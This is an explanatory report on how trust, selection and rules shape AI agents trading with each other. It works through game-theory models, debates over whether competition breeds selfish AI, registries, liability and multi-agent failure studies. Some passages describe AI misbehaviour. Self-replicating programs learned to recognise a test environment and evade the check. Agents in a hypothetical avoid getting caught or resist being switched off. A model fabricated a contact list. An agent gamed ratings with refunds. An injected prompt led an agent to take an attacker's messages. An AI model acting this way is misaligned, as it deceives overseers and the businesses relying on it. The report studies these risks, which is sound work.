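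Selection also acts on the agents that do the trusting, and a buyer that checks everything spends some of its earnings on checking. Han, Perret and Powers (2020), in *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines*, modelled this with a population of 100 agents that play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs, for 50 rounds by default. Two cooperators get 1 each per round, and two defectors get nothing. An agent that defects against a cooperator gets 2, and the cooperator loses 1. An agent that checks what its partner did and responds to it gives up 0.25 per round. Agents tend to copy others that earn more, and occasionally one tries a different strategy at random.

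| Strategy | What it does |
|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Cooperates and never checks |
| Always defect | Defects and never checks |
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperates first, then checks every round and copies the partner's last move |
| Trust-based cooperator | Plays tit-for-tat until the partner's cooperative moves outnumber its defections by three, then cooperates and checks only 25 per cent of the time; returns to tit-for-tat if it catches a defection |
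| Trust-based defector | Plays tit-for-tat up to the same point, then always defects |

Over 50 rounds, a tit-for-tat player checks on its partner 50 times, at a total cost of 12.5, while a trust-based cooperator with a reliable partner checks about 15 times, at a total cost of 3.7. When checking was free, the population consisted mostly of one or the other. As the cost per check rose, tit-for-tat became rare, and trust-based cooperators were the most common type up to a cost of about 0.3. At much higher costs, permanent defectors took over, although cooperation remained more frequent than it would have been without the trust-based strategies.

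The trusting strategy has to keep checking its partner occasionally. If it checks in 25 per cent of rounds, a trust-based defector manages about four defections, worth 8, before it is caught, and earns nothing afterwards. An honest partner would have earned close to 47 over the same rounds. If the cooperator checks only once in 50 rounds on average, the defector manages about 31 defections, worth 61, and so earns more than it would by being honest. Han and colleagues found that trust-based cooperators did best at an intermediate rate of checking. When a check reduced the payoff only slightly and trusters rarely checked, the presence of trust-based strategies even reduced cooperation in the population.

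High stakes also favoured betrayal. In interactions of about 20 rounds with payoffs a thousand times larger, trust-based defectors were by far the most common type, and trust-based cooperators almost vanished. The cooperators returned when relationships lasted longer. A purchasing program that relaxes its checks after three good deliveries may therefore work well for regular small orders but be badly exposed to betrayal on a very large one.

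### Broken agreements, revenge and apology

These agents never act by mistake, whereas a real supplier can miss a delivery date despite every effort. In *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements*, Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues (2015) added mistakes and formal agreements. Before play starts, an agent can pay to propose that both sides cooperate in every round. The agreement ends when either side defects, and the defector pays compensation. If each agent errs 10 per cent of the time, two partners who intend to cooperate both avoid mistakes in 81 per cent of rounds, so their agreement lasts about five rounds on average.

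The most successful agents proposed agreements, kept them and, once a partner had broken one, defected in all the remaining rounds. Martinez-Vaquero and his co-authors call this response revenge. It did better than walking away, and usually better than returning to tit-for-tat. Cooperation was still more frequent than in a population without agreements, but an honest mistake could end a profitable relationship.

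The advantage of revenge over walking away may not hold in commerce. In the model, an agent earns nothing by leaving and nothing when both sides defect, so revenge can earn more only by exploiting offenders that go on cooperating. The pump manufacturer would do better to stop ordering, because revenge would mean accepting the next crate and refusing to pay for it, which would make the manufacturer a cheat too.

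In a second version of the model, an offender can apologise by making a payment, and a forgiving partner then continues the agreement as before. If cooperating costs 1 and an apology costs 0.6, an agent can defect and apologise in every round and save 0.4 each time. Agents that did this took over whenever an apology cost less than cooperating, and they pushed cooperation below the level that revenge alone sustained. Agents that apologised and forgave did best when an apology cost more than cooperating but less than the compensation for breaking the agreement. When an apology cost far too much, around 7 in one setting, revenge returned.

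Printing "sorry" costs a program nothing, but an apology can work if it comes with a payment, because a repeated exploiter cannot afford to keep paying. *When It's Good to Feel Bad*, which models guilt, adds that an apology can also work if nobody can fake it. That is hard to arrange for a program that can write anything. *Employing AI to Better Understand Our Morals* reports that apologies are uncommon between agents that have made no commitment to each other, particularly when apologising is costly. Apologies therefore fit naturally into contracts. If a supplier saves 300 by serving another customer first, the contract could require it to pay more than 300 with its apology for a late delivery, but less than the penalty for abandoning the order.

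In *Conditions for the Evolution of Apology and Forgiveness*, Lenaerts, Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues (2016) apply these results to software that acts for people. They warn that agents that always took revenge would leave their users to settle every quarrel. They also suggest asking for less compensation from partners with better reputations.

### Trust that agents learn

A population can change its behaviour without replacing any of its members. Birk (2001), in *Learning to Trust*, gave each of 100 agents a list of strategies instead of a single strategy. The agents played in groups of ten. Each agent decided how much to invest, and the group shared the proceeds equally, so an agent could profit from the others' investments without making its own. The better a strategy's past returns, the more likely the agent was to use it again.

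Each agent also displayed a label that had no meaning at first. The agent could change its label before any game. Agents learned which labels to prefer in partners and which to display themselves. Cooperation and trust grew together, without agents breeding or copying one another.

The result was less stable than in Birk's earlier evolutionary experiments, in which one cooperative strategy and trust in one label became dominant. This is because agents that learn keep bad strategies among their options. When trust in a label was high, some agent would eventually display it and invest nothing. This brought a high return, so the agent did it again, and others discovered the same trick. Cooperation collapsed, then recovered once cheating was no longer advantageous. A freely chosen label, like a free name, does not tie an agent to its past.

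A market operator could not copy the numerical thresholds from these models, which all leave out a great deal. Their agents choose from a short list of moves, while a language model can invent a new excuse or cheat only on an order where the gain is worth it. A trust-based cooperator's check always reveals the truth, and the stakes stay the same throughout a relationship. In the models of trust and commitment, an agent also never hears from third parties how its partner treated them.

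### Natural selection or domestication

The same reasoning has led to a dispute about AI as a whole. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that competition will make the most influential AI agents selfish. He uses the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. AI agents meet all three, because developers build many different ones, base new ones on old ones and copy the successful ones more often.

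His argument then has two premises:

1. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and the circumstances that produce altruism in nature are unlikely to hold for AI.
2. Natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition weakens the safety measures that people would otherwise apply.

In one example, some firms tell their agents never to break the law, while others tell theirs not to get caught. Agents told only not to get caught have more options, so they tend to do better, and rival firms copy them. An agent can also spread by appearing useful when it isn't, or by making itself hard to switch off. Agents can spread in all these ways without a selfish motive.

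Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions and that blind selection tends to produce selfish creatures. But dog breeding also meets those conditions, and breeders have produced many obedient and gentle dogs by not letting aggressive ones reproduce. The result depends on who controls reproduction. Boudry and Friederich regard AI systems as domesticated as long as people decide which ones to develop, release and withdraw. If AI systems began to copy themselves without supervision and compete for resources, they would have "gone feral", which both sides agree would be dangerous.

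The disagreement is therefore about the second premise, specifically whether people's own criteria still decide which agents spread when firms compete. Hendrycks thinks competition overrides those criteria. As evidence, he notes that neural networks, which nobody fully understands, have replaced programs whose rules people could inspect. Boudry and Friederich reply that aviation and nuclear power became safer under competition because customers, regulators and courts punished companies for accidents. For instance, Pan Am's security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to its bankruptcy.

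Part of the dispute is also about what "selfish" means. Hendrycks counts behaviour as selfish if it helps AI spread at people's expense, even when a program only takes over someone's job. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates his argument, also counts it as selfish when AI systems help people develop more intelligent but less interpretable ones. For Boudry and Friederich, a system is selfish in the full sense if it wants to continue existing regardless of what its designers want. A perfectly obedient program could therefore be selfish by Hendrycks's definition but not by theirs.

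The comparison with aviation works best where misconduct is visible. Nobody can hide an airliner crash, so q is close to 1, but a customer whose drawings leak may never find out which agent leaked them. Breeders can also select only for what they can observe, and Boudry and Friederich mention that crops such as potatoes sometimes became poisonous during breeding. Similarly, a firm that judges sales programs by revenue may end up with one that is good at lying.

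Domestication also does not ensure that one firm's agent will treat other firms well. The pump manufacturer's supplier chooses its own agent, and may want one that is loyal to the supplier and hard on everyone else. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that people have bred fighting dogs and that domesticated does not mean safe. The manufacturer can influence the supplier's choice only by refusing to deal with agents that treat it badly, which again requires knowing how those agents have behaved in the past.

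### Ways to steer selection

Eiben, Ellers and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Evolution*, propose directly controlling the reproduction of physical robots that can build modified copies of themselves. They would allow it only in central facilities that limit the number of new robots, test each one before release and have a switch to stop production. They also suggest using simulations to predict where evolution is heading and giving robots values such as having no wish to reproduce independently. Since later generations may lose those values, the facility would have to test for them in every new robot.

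Eiben and his co-authors list ways in which robots might escape these controls. They could find another way to reproduce, which people might prevent by controlling an essential ingredient. They could stop reporting data, so each might need a flight recorder like an aircraft's. Or they could evolve big eyes and appealing sounds that make people reluctant to switch them off. Software is harder to confine than robots because copying a program needs no factory. Whoever controls its weights or the computers it runs on would have to do the facility's job.

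Another approach is to shape the environment so that only agents that serve people survive. Rainey (2023), an evolutionary biologist, thinks this would reduce the danger but doubts that anyone can do it reliably. He describes an experiment by Charles Ofria with Avida, a system in which small programs copy themselves and mutate. Ofria wanted to stop mutants from multiplying faster than their parents, so he moved each new mutant to a test environment, measured how fast it multiplied and deleted it if it was too fast. Mutants soon evolved that recognised the test environment and paused their copying there, so they passed the test, returned to the main environment and took over. Ofria then varied the test environment at random, and the programs evolved ways of hedging against that as well.

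Boudry and Friederich consider the objection that a selfish AI could pretend to be docile while people select it. They reply that this is nearly circular, because the AI would already have to be selfish. Ofria's experiment bears on this reply because his programs had no motives at all, yet selection produced variants that behaved differently when tested. However, the programs were only partly domesticated, since Ofria controlled the test but speed still determined which programs multiplied in the main environment.

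Rewards for verified conduct would change what pays in the main environment itself. Suppose an auditor examines a share v of all dealings and adds a bonus b for each one it finds honest. Honesty then spreads when

r + v × b > (1 − q) × t

With r = 3, t = 5 and q = 0.2, an exploiter averages 4, so without a bonus honest agents become a smaller share of the population. If the auditor examines half of all dealings, a bonus above 2 reverses this. If it also mistakes one fraud in five for an honest dealing, the bonus must exceed about 2.4. The auditor must also verify the right thing, because a bonus for satisfied customers would have rewarded the unreasonable refunds granted by Shao and colleagues' customer-service agent.

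### Agents that bred on a blockchain

In December 2024, Marvin Tong and the Phala Network team launched Spore.fun, an experiment in selection among agents in a real market. Hu and Rong (2025) studied it in *Spore in the Wild*, using blockchain data, 17,232 posts by its original agent and interviews with two developers. Each agent issues its own cryptocurrency token, promotes it on the social network X and uses the proceeds to rent computing power. If the token's total value reaches $500,000, the agent's code creates offspring with slightly altered settings. An agent that misses the target within a set period, such as 14 days, must delete itself.

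The agents produced two offspring in the second generation, then six, four and one in the next three. By 18 May 2025 only the original agent was still running. Thirteen births are too few to show whether selfish traits were spreading, and Hu and Rong did not measure whether the agents kept their promises.

Honesty played no part in the rule for reproduction. By buying tokens, people decided which agents reproduced, but speculators buy what they expect others to want. Two of the offspring, Adam and Eve, attracted large sums almost as soon as their tokens appeared, before buyers could learn much about them. Human choice was not enough to domesticate these agents. They resembled the house cat, which Boudry and Friederich give as an example of incomplete domestication because most cats choose their own mates.

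The developers kept some control through a switch that could terminate any agent, and X could suspend an agent's account. The developers also had to keep changing the environment. Trading bots called snipers bought up the supply of new tokens immediately, which wiped out one early generation. The developers spread the next launch across seven candidate tokens, but this penalised ordinary buyers, who complained. They then had agents try out launches at random and abandon any that looked suspicious.

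Screening at birth would have missed a difference between Adam and Eve, two agents with identical code. Within about two weeks, Adam was rejecting any features for human interaction in its offspring, while Eve welcomed people's suggestions. Hu and Rong attribute the split to the different experiences each agent kept in its memory. Internet users also exploited this memory by repeating an insult until an agent began to use it. Tests of new agents would therefore have to continue after release, as with any agent that learns.

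A better birth rule could require evidence of good conduct as well as a high price. For example, an agent might promise buyers that it will keep a fixed share of its money in reserve, and the platform could let it reproduce only if it had done so. Transfers on the blockchain are public, so q would be close to 1 for that promise. A rich backer could still buy enough tokens to lift the price to $500,000, but could not hide a broken promise about the reserve. The blockchain would help much less in judging what the agent told buyers on X about future profits.

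## Who can set and enforce rules between agents

A market can favour honest agents only if someone can set a rule, find out who breaks it and respond. Who can do this depends mainly on who runs the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share.

| Setting | What trust rests on | Who can apply controls |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation governs every agent | Direct knowledge of where each agent came from | That organisation |
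| Several organisations share an agreed framework | The agreement, and the systems that enforce it | Each organisation for its own agents; the framework for what passes between them |
| Nobody governs the whole | Whatever an agent can verify, or infer from behaviour | Each organisation for its own agents; everything else needs collective action |

A firm chooses its setting when it decides where to deploy its agents, but it can end up in a different one without noticing. Suppose the pump manufacturer builds a program to answer customers' questions and treats it as an in-house system because it expects only people to use it. If a customer sends an agent instead, the program will be interacting with software that the manufacturer doesn't control and never tested it with. A separate interface for agents wouldn't solve this, since an agent could use the one meant for people without identifying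 itself.

### One organisation governs every agent

The manufacturer might use one agent to plan production, another to buy parts and a third to make payments. It can read all their logs, rewrite their instructions and switch them off.

It can also dictate how agents communicate, which prevents many failures. In a study that Reid and colleagues cite, about a third of the failures in multi-agent systems were failures of coordination between agents. Reid and colleagues give the example of a contractor who asks a company chatbot for a flight to Sydney. The chatbot passes the request on as a sentence, and the booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, so it books business class from the wrong airport. If the chatbot had to fill in a form, the empty fields for airport and cabin class would stop the booking until the chatbot had asked the contractor for them.

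Limits on one agent don't work if it can get another to act for it. The planning agent may have no permission to make payments, but the payment agent might assume that any internal request has been approved. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. The remedy is to check that the manufacturer has authorised each payment, and to give each agent in a chain narrower powers than the one before it. Agents that start other agents also need a shutdown command that reaches all of them, and a limit on how long they can run in case the command fails.

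The manufacturer has full authority over its agents but may not have enough time to review their decisions. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each decision gets through 84 in a seven-hour day. If the agents send 400 a day, the manufacturer needs five reviewers. Otherwise, it must slow the agents down or approve low-risk decisions automatically. Reid and colleagues suggest adding known errors to the queue to measure how many the reviewers catch.

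An owner can also act too late. In mid-2025, in AI Village, a public experiment run by the non-profit Sage, OpenAI's model o3 referred to a list of 93 contacts that did not exist. Claude Sonnet created an empty file named after the list, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days, although people kept telling them there was no such list. Sage banned o3 only after months of similar fabrications, and the ban applied only in the Village.

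Some problems remain even when all the agents have a single owner. Agents that are safe individually can be unsafe together, so testers have to run the whole system over many rounds. The number of possible situations multiplies with every agent they add. Firms also learn little from one another's mistakes, because they have reason to keep embarrassing failures private.

### Several organisations share a framework

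In the second setting that Reid and colleagues describe, a framework has two layers, an agreement that the organisations sign and the technical infrastructure that their agents use. They compare this to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems but is routine because both countries work within the rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization.

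In a marketplace for machined parts, the marketplace's agreement could define "delivery" and specify who pays if it is late, while the infrastructure rejects orders with missing fields. A manufacturer can then deal with an unfamiliar supplier because the marketplace holds both to the same terms.

Each firm can no longer undo a mistake by itself. In another example from Reid and colleagues, a company authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000 on servers. During several days of negotiation, the company realises it meant $10,000 and corrects the limit. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. The company now depends on the marketplace's dispute process. The agent should have checked again before committing, and the marketplace could have provided a cooling-off period.

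Investigators also need help from the framework, because each firm's logs cover only its own systems. Reid and colleagues recommend that each participant sign the record of what its agents did, and that a shared, tamper-evident log join these records. A firm that has signed a record cannot later present a different version, though the signature doesn't prove that the record is true.

Software vendors may adopt incompatible standards, which would keep their customers' agents from using the same infrastructure. Independent firms also still lack well-developed shared testing grounds where their agents could interact before real money is involved.

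### Electronic institutions

Computer scientists designed frameworks of this kind long before language-model agents. *Regulating Virtual Interactions* (Noriega, 2007) starts from the fish auction in Blanes, a Catalan port. Fishermen deliver their catch to the auction house, which weighs and labels it. An auctioneer calls falling prices until a buyer says "mine", which commits the buyer to pay. The auction house makes that commitment dependable by admitting only buyers with enough credit. Buyers and fishermen don't need to trust each other, because each deals with the auction house.

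An electronic institution does the same for software. It is a restricted environment in which only certain messages count, and each has a fixed consequence. Moving the auction online required some changes, such as adding a way to break ties, because two agents with the same strategy could keep making identical bids for ever.

Noriega sorts the rules into three groups. In a parts market, for example, interaction conventions would cover who may bid and when. Grounding conventions would connect messages to physical things, such as a label to a crate. Enabling conventions would give messages effect in the outside world, usually through contracts, so that sending "accepted" creates a real debt.

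d'Inverno, Luck and colleagues, in *Communicating Open Systems*, give a formal model. An institution consists of scenes, such as registration, auction and payment, each with its own script of permitted messages. The scripts refer to roles instead of named agents, and a network of connections determines which scene an agent may enter next. Esteva, de la Cruz and colleagues (2004), in *Engineering Open Multi-Agent Systems as Electronic Institutions*, provide tools for specifying, analysing and running such institutions. García-Camino, Rodríguez-Aguilar and colleagues (2006), in *Norm-Oriented Programming of Electronic Institutions*, write each agent's permissions, prohibitions and obligations as explicit rules. The pump market might have these:

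| Kind of rule | Example | What the platform does |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | A buyer's agent may place orders up to the credit it has deposited | Ignores larger orders |
| Prohibition | A supplier's agent may not raise a price after the buyer accepts it | Discards the new price |
| Obligation | A supplier that accepts an order must deliver within 21 days | Punishes a failure, since it cannot force a delivery |

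The platform can make the first two kinds of breach impossible because they consist of messages, but it can't make a lorry arrive. *Specifying and Enforcing Norms in Artificial Institutions* (Fornara and Colombetti, 2008) argues that designers of an open system can't assume autonomous agents will comply, so they have to specify sanctions as well as rules.

Noriega's institutions require only that an agent can communicate, and they don't rely on assumptions about its intentions or reasoning. This suits language models, whose reasoning is hard to inspect. But the rules cover only what agents say in the institution's own vocabulary. If a supplier's agent writes "we'll put you first next month" in a free-text field, the institution won't record an obligation.

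An agent can also leave the institution. Reid and colleagues describe a demonstration in which Zenity Labs inserted text that made an agent open a new chat channel and take messages from an attacker there. A purchasing agent that follows a supplier's link to another site loses the marketplace's protection, so its owner should limit it to approved services.

### A delivery rule from breach to appeal

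When the supplier's agent accepts the order for 100 parts, the platform takes the buyer's 7,000 and a deposit of 700 from the supplier. It then records an obligation to deliver by the end of day 21. The marketplace agreement defines delivery as the moment a carrier presents the parts at the buyer's gate during opening hours. Lopes Cardoso (2010) likewise treats dealings in open systems as governed by norms, which specify what an agent should do in a given situation.

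1. **Breach.** Day 21 ends and the platform has received no delivery message.
2. **Detection.** The platform compares the date with the obligation, asks the buyer's agent whether the parts have come, and marks the order late.
3. **Sanction.** It freezes the deposit, enters a failure in the supplier's record and limits the supplier's new orders to 700 each. Unless the supplier objects within two days, the buyer gets the deposit and may cancel the order.
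4. **Appeal.** The supplier's agent objects and submits the carrier's signed log. A lorry reached the gate at 15:40 on day 21, and the buyer's staff sent it away because the loading bay was full.
5. **Ruling.** A human arbitrator decides that this counts as delivery under the agreement. The platform returns the deposit, changes the failure to a success and lifts the limit, and the buyer pays for the second trip.

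A program could detect the missing message, but the dispute was about what a word meant. Reid and colleagues warn that firms may mean different things by the same term, such as "deadline", even on a standard form. Without the agreement's definition, the arbitrator would have had much less basis for a decision.

For a supplier with a short record, the correction can matter more than the 700. If a newcomer has succeeded in both of its two orders, one falsely recorded failure lowers its beta estimate from 0.75 to 0.60. The pump order requires 0.7, so the newcomer may not get another chance.

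The temporary limit is a compromise between waiting for the ruling, which would let a cheat take large orders in the meantime, and expelling suppliers immediately, which would ruin some honest ones because of a full loading bay. Appeals also have to be affordable. If an arbitrator charges 400, no supplier will contest a penalty of 50, even an unjust one, so small disputes need a cheaper procedure.

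### Legal terms and arbitration

Two agents that meet outside a marketplace may have no agreement to appeal to. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit that resolves disputes outside the courts, and Integra Ledger say that deals between agents typically lack verifiable terms, a defined jurisdiction and a clear way to seek redress, according to The Paypers' *AAA and Integra Ledger launch agentic commerce legal protocol*. Both organisations are promoting a remedy, the Legal Context Protocol, which they launched in June 2026. The AAA's *AAA and industry leaders launch legal protocol for agentic commerce* (2026) presents it as an open standard that lets agents find and verify legal terms, consent and dispute procedures.

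The protocol links a hash, or fingerprint, of the terms to the payment. If the two sides later disagree, they can show which version of the contract applied. In the pump order, this would settle how the contract defined delivery, but not whether a lorry came. The American Arbitration Association's *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?* acknowledges that the protocol doesn't address models' mistakes or agents that exceed their authority.

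Two drafts on the website of the IETF, the internet standards body, deal with disputes between agents. One of them, the Agentic Dispute Protocol (IETF, 2025), offers a machine-readable procedure, on the grounds that existing arbitration rules can't handle the number and speed of these disputes. The IETF published this version in October 2025, and it was due to expire in April 2026.

ADRP, an IETF draft from September 2026, would have software automatically resolve questions that cryptography can answer, such as whether the carrier's signature is valid. Questions of meaning, such as whether a lorry at the gate counts as a delivery, would go to arbitration. The ruling would be added to the original record without erasing it, and anyone who later checked the record would have to give the ruling precedence. ADRP would also index rulings by contract template, so that the next dispute over the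 same clause could start from the previous ruling.

Most of these instruments bind nobody yet.

| Instrument | Status | Use in the pump order |
|---|---|---|
| Marketplace agreement | Binds the firms that sign it | Defines delivery, sets the deposit and provides for an arbitrator |
| Legal Context Protocol | Voluntary standard | Preserves proof of the terms |
| Agentic Dispute Protocol and ADRP | Drafts without official standing | Would carry a dispute from the agents to a decision |
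| Framework by Reid and colleagues, which the Australian government commissioned | Guidance that imposes no duties | Tells the manufacturer which controls it can apply itself |

A voluntary protocol can become binding if firms write it into a contract. ADRP would do this by having the parties sign an arbitration mandate alongside their payment authorisations. The draft treats the mandate as a written arbitration agreement under the US Federal Arbitration Act, which generally requires courts to uphold such agreements.

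### Rules that the members write themselves

The participants in a framework can write its rules themselves, without an operator doing it for them. Ostrom, in *Beyond Markets and States*, reports laboratory experiments in which isolated, anonymous people took too much from a shared resource. When they could simply talk to one another, they took less and earned more as a group. Large studies of irrigation in Nepal and of forests around the world also challenge the assumption that governments always manage resources better than the people who use them.

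In *Axiomatisation of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organising Institutions*, Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis apply this approach to software agents that compete for scarce resources without central control. They expect agents to break rules by accident and on purpose, so they care more about whether the method of dividing a resource will last than about finding the best division.

If 20 suppliers share a laboratory that can test 100 batches a day, a fixed quota gives each of them five tests. When eight suppliers are closed, 40 tests go unused. The suppliers' agents could vote to release unused tests each morning. An agent that books more than its share might lose one test the next day for a first offence, a week's tests for a second, and its membership for a third. Light penalties for first offences make sense if some overbooking is accidental. Reid and colleagues list monitoring, enforceable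 quotas and graduated sanctions among the conditions under which people have sustained shared resources.

Some of the conditions that made this work for farmers don't hold for software agents. Villagers who share a canal can't add fake members to their group, but one operator could register 21 fake suppliers and outvote the 20 real ones. Members also tend to write rules that suit themselves. The suppliers might agree to test fewer batches, and the pump manufacturer, which has no vote, would receive more faulty parts.

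### Nobody governs the whole

On the open internet, a purchasing agent may meet a seller that has signed no agreement and that nobody vouches for. Good behaviour is weak evidence that such a seller is honest, because a dishonest agent can behave well until a large order arrives. Reid and colleagues therefore advise firms to assume that any counterparty may be hostile, however cooperative it seems.

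They see two ways to deploy an agent under those conditions. A firm can restrict the agent until it can do little harm. The manufacturer's agent might only collect quotes on a standard form and leave the ordering to a person. Or a firm can give its agent wide powers and have it deal with agents that follow the same voluntary standards, using public registries to check who they are. This second approach is polycentric governance, in which several independent authorities operate in the same domain.

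The public infrastructure for setting and enforcing rules between agents is immature. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, researchers could trace more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 people. If that count is complete, each person had 88 agents on average, so recommendations from 50 agents might reflect one person's opinion. A stock exchange can suspend trading in its own market, but it is unclear who could stop agents on many platforms at once if a failure spread across them, or whether the law would protect whoever did so.

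### Central or decentralised registries

A register of agents and their owners would help in all these cases. People disagree about whether one body should run it.

A central registry can withdraw an agent's identity in one place, and everyone who consults it sees the change. It can also require each owner to register once, which makes it harder to use fake agents as references. But its operator could exclude competitors' agents, and an attacker who broke into it could forge identities for the whole market. It would also need authority across many countries. Reid and colleagues note that commercial platforms have no incentive to issue identities to agents they don't control, and that nobody has the standing to make every agent register.

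In a decentralised system, many bodies issue credentials in a common format, and each buyer decides which issuers to accept. No operator can shut out a rival, and the technical standards are already mature. But a fraudster needs only one careless issuer to get a credential. If buyers respond by accepting only a few famous issuers, honest agents with credentials from smaller ones lose business.

Withdrawing a credential is also harder, because no central body is in contact with everyone who might rely on it. Current systems get around this by making credentials expire quickly. If credentials last a day, a banned agent can keep trading for up to a day, and an agent handling a three-week order has to renew 21 times. Cutting the lifetime to an hour limits the banned agent to at most an hour of further trading, but raises the number of renewals to 504.

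Reid and colleagues point to Let's Encrypt, a free, automated service that issues website certificates and became almost universal. It combines the two approaches, because it is one large issuer in a system where browsers decide which issuers to accept. The same arrangement could work for agents, preferably with a shared list of withdrawn credentials. But a Let's Encrypt certificate shows only that someone controls a web address. A registry that recorded who must answer for an agent's promises would have to verify the owner, which costs more and is harder to automate. Reid and colleagues think a government-funded standards body may be best placed to organise this, and that none has taken it on.

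### Liability for the deployer or sanctions on the agent

If the supplier's agent promises parts that never arrive, the supplier is the obvious party to pay compensation, because it chose the agent, can afford to pay, and can change the agent's instructions. An agent has no money except what its owner gives it. Reid and colleagues add that an AI system can't be held answerable for its actions, so they want an identifiable person or organisation to answer for each agent.

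Liability has gaps, though. The supplier may be abroad or out of business, or the fault may lie in a model that a vendor updated without telling the supplier. Some harm results from the combined actions of many agents, each reasonable on its own, so no single party is at fault. An agent can also keep running after the firm that deployed it has closed, and then there may be nobody to sue.

Sanctioning the agent itself avoids some of these difficulties, because a platform can suspend an agent within seconds, without going to court or knowing who owns it. But the owner can bring it back under a new name. If the supplier runs 50 copies of the same agent, suspending one leaves 49 running with the same fault, so the platform would have to suspend the whole version. Suspension also won't improve the behavior of an agent that doesn't consider future losses.

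Suspension limits the damage while people establish what happened, and liability gives the owner a reason to prevent a repeat. The 700 deposit in the pump market partly serves both purposes. The platform can freeze it at once, without finding the supplier or winning a lawsuit, and the money belongs to the firm that can correct the agent. If an agent has no known owner, a deposit may be the only penalty that causes anyone a loss, provided the platform requires it before the first deal.

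### Agents that change after approval

Approval procedures usually assume that the thing approved will stay the same. According to Reid and colleagues, conventional risk management requires an assessor to list everything a new system will do before it is used, which is impossible for a general-purpose agent even if it never changes. They mention that a firm could instead approve each of the agent's plans rather than the agent itself, or extend the agent's responsibilities as evidence accumulates, as it would for an apprentice. Both alternatives would cope better with change, but the law requires neither.

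Once the European Union's AI Act applies its duties for high-risk systems, a provider that substantially modifies such a system will need a new conformity assessment. If the system continues to learn in use, as some agents do, changes that the provider specified in the original assessment won't require a new assessment. Buying machined parts isn't among the Act's high-risk uses, so the pump manufacturer can't rely on this rule.

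The delivery rule in the parts market still applies when an agent changes, because it refers only to what the agent does. But it takes effect after the parts are late, and gives no warning that the supplier has replaced its model. The Legal Context Protocol has a similar limit, since its hash identifies the contract and not the agent that accepted it.

A marketplace could fill the gap by suspending an agent's approval whenever the agent changes, until it has been retested. It would have to define what counts as a change. Agents would lose their approval after every deal if each new memory counted, but a rule that counted only a new model would miss Shao and colleagues' customer-service agent, which learned from its ratings to hand out refunds. The marketplace could instead send every agent the same trial orders each week and require a new approval when the answers shift noticeably, whatever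 the cause.

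## Why sound trust between agents can still end badly

The pump manufacturer's agent may have an accurate, up-to-date estimate of every supplier and still produce a bad result. The step from trust to good results depends on five premises:

1. The trustor's estimate of the trustee is accurate.
2. The trustor acts on that estimate.
3. The trustee does the task.
4. The task serves the trustor's principal.
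5. The task harms nobody else.

Any of these can fail while the other four hold.

| What fails | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The estimate is accurate | False complaints lead the buyer's agent to rate a reliable supplier at 0.6, so it orders from a dearer one, which delivers | The manufacturer pays 8,000 instead of 7,000 |
| The trustor acts on it | The agent correctly puts a supplier's fault rate at 1 per cent but inspects every batch anyway | Each inspection costs 100 and prevents an expected loss of 20 |
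| The trustee does the task | The agent correctly rates a supplier at 0.96 and orders, but the lorry crashes | The manufacturer loses 7,000 on an order that was worth placing |
| The task serves the principal | Perfect parts arrive on time for a pump that the manufacturer no longer makes | The manufacturer has paid 7,000 for scrap |
| The task harms nobody else | The supplier delivers perfect parts and pours its used quenching oil into a river | People downstream bear a cost that appears in neither firm's accounts |

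Better records improve estimates of whether a trustee will perform, and penalties make some trustees more likely to do so. But a supplier's delivery record can't show whether the manufacturer needed the parts or where the oil went. Even estimates that are right about each agent can be wrong about what the agents will achieve together.

### Ten reliable agents in a row

Suppose an order passes through ten agents. One turns the drawing into a parts list, another books the machines, another arranges the lorry, and so on. Each does its step correctly 98 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are independent and any mistake ruins the order, the chance that all ten succeed is

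0.98¹⁰ = 0.817

| Agents in the chain | Chance that all succeed | Expected profit on the pump order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 2,800 |
| 5 | 90% | 2,039 |
| 10 | 82% | 1,171 |
| 18 | 70% (just under) | −49 |

With 18 agents in the chain, the manufacturer should not place the order, even though each agent is right to trust the one before it. For a chain of ten to succeed 98 per cent of the time, each agent would have to succeed 99.8 per cent of the time, which means cutting its error rate from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent. Checks between the steps may be easier to arrange. If they catch and repair half of all mistakes, each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time and the chain of ten succeeds 90 per cent of the time.

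The calculation changes if the agents make their mistakes on the same orders. If all ten ran on one model and always failed together, the whole chain would succeed 98 per cent of the time. Shared mistakes therefore make a chain more reliable, but they also make an agent much less likely to catch another's errors when that is its job.

Real teams of agents have often done much worse than 82 per cent. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,642 runs of seven systems in which language-model agents work together. These systems failed on 41 to 86.7 per cent of their tasks. Of the faults they identified, 44.2 per cent were flaws in system design, such as agents repeating steps or not recognising when to stop. Another 32.3 per cent were misalignments between agents, and 23.5 per cent were failures to verify the work properly.

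The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the failure rates are a poor guide to current agents, but the breakdown of failures is more informative. Agents ignored another agent's input in only 1.9 per cent of cases. The largest group of faults came from how people had set the system up, and the agents would not have fixed these by judging one another's reliability better.

Discussion between agents can also introduce errors. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examines 3,211 failed runs in which agents worked through medical, financial, coding and other problems over several rounds. Most runs failed because the agents left a mistake uncorrected or settled on the wrong answer, and many failures appeared only after the agents had seen each other's answers. Some groups suppressed a correct answer because only a minority held it. The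 study covers only failed runs, so it doesn't show how often discussion saved a group from a wrong answer.

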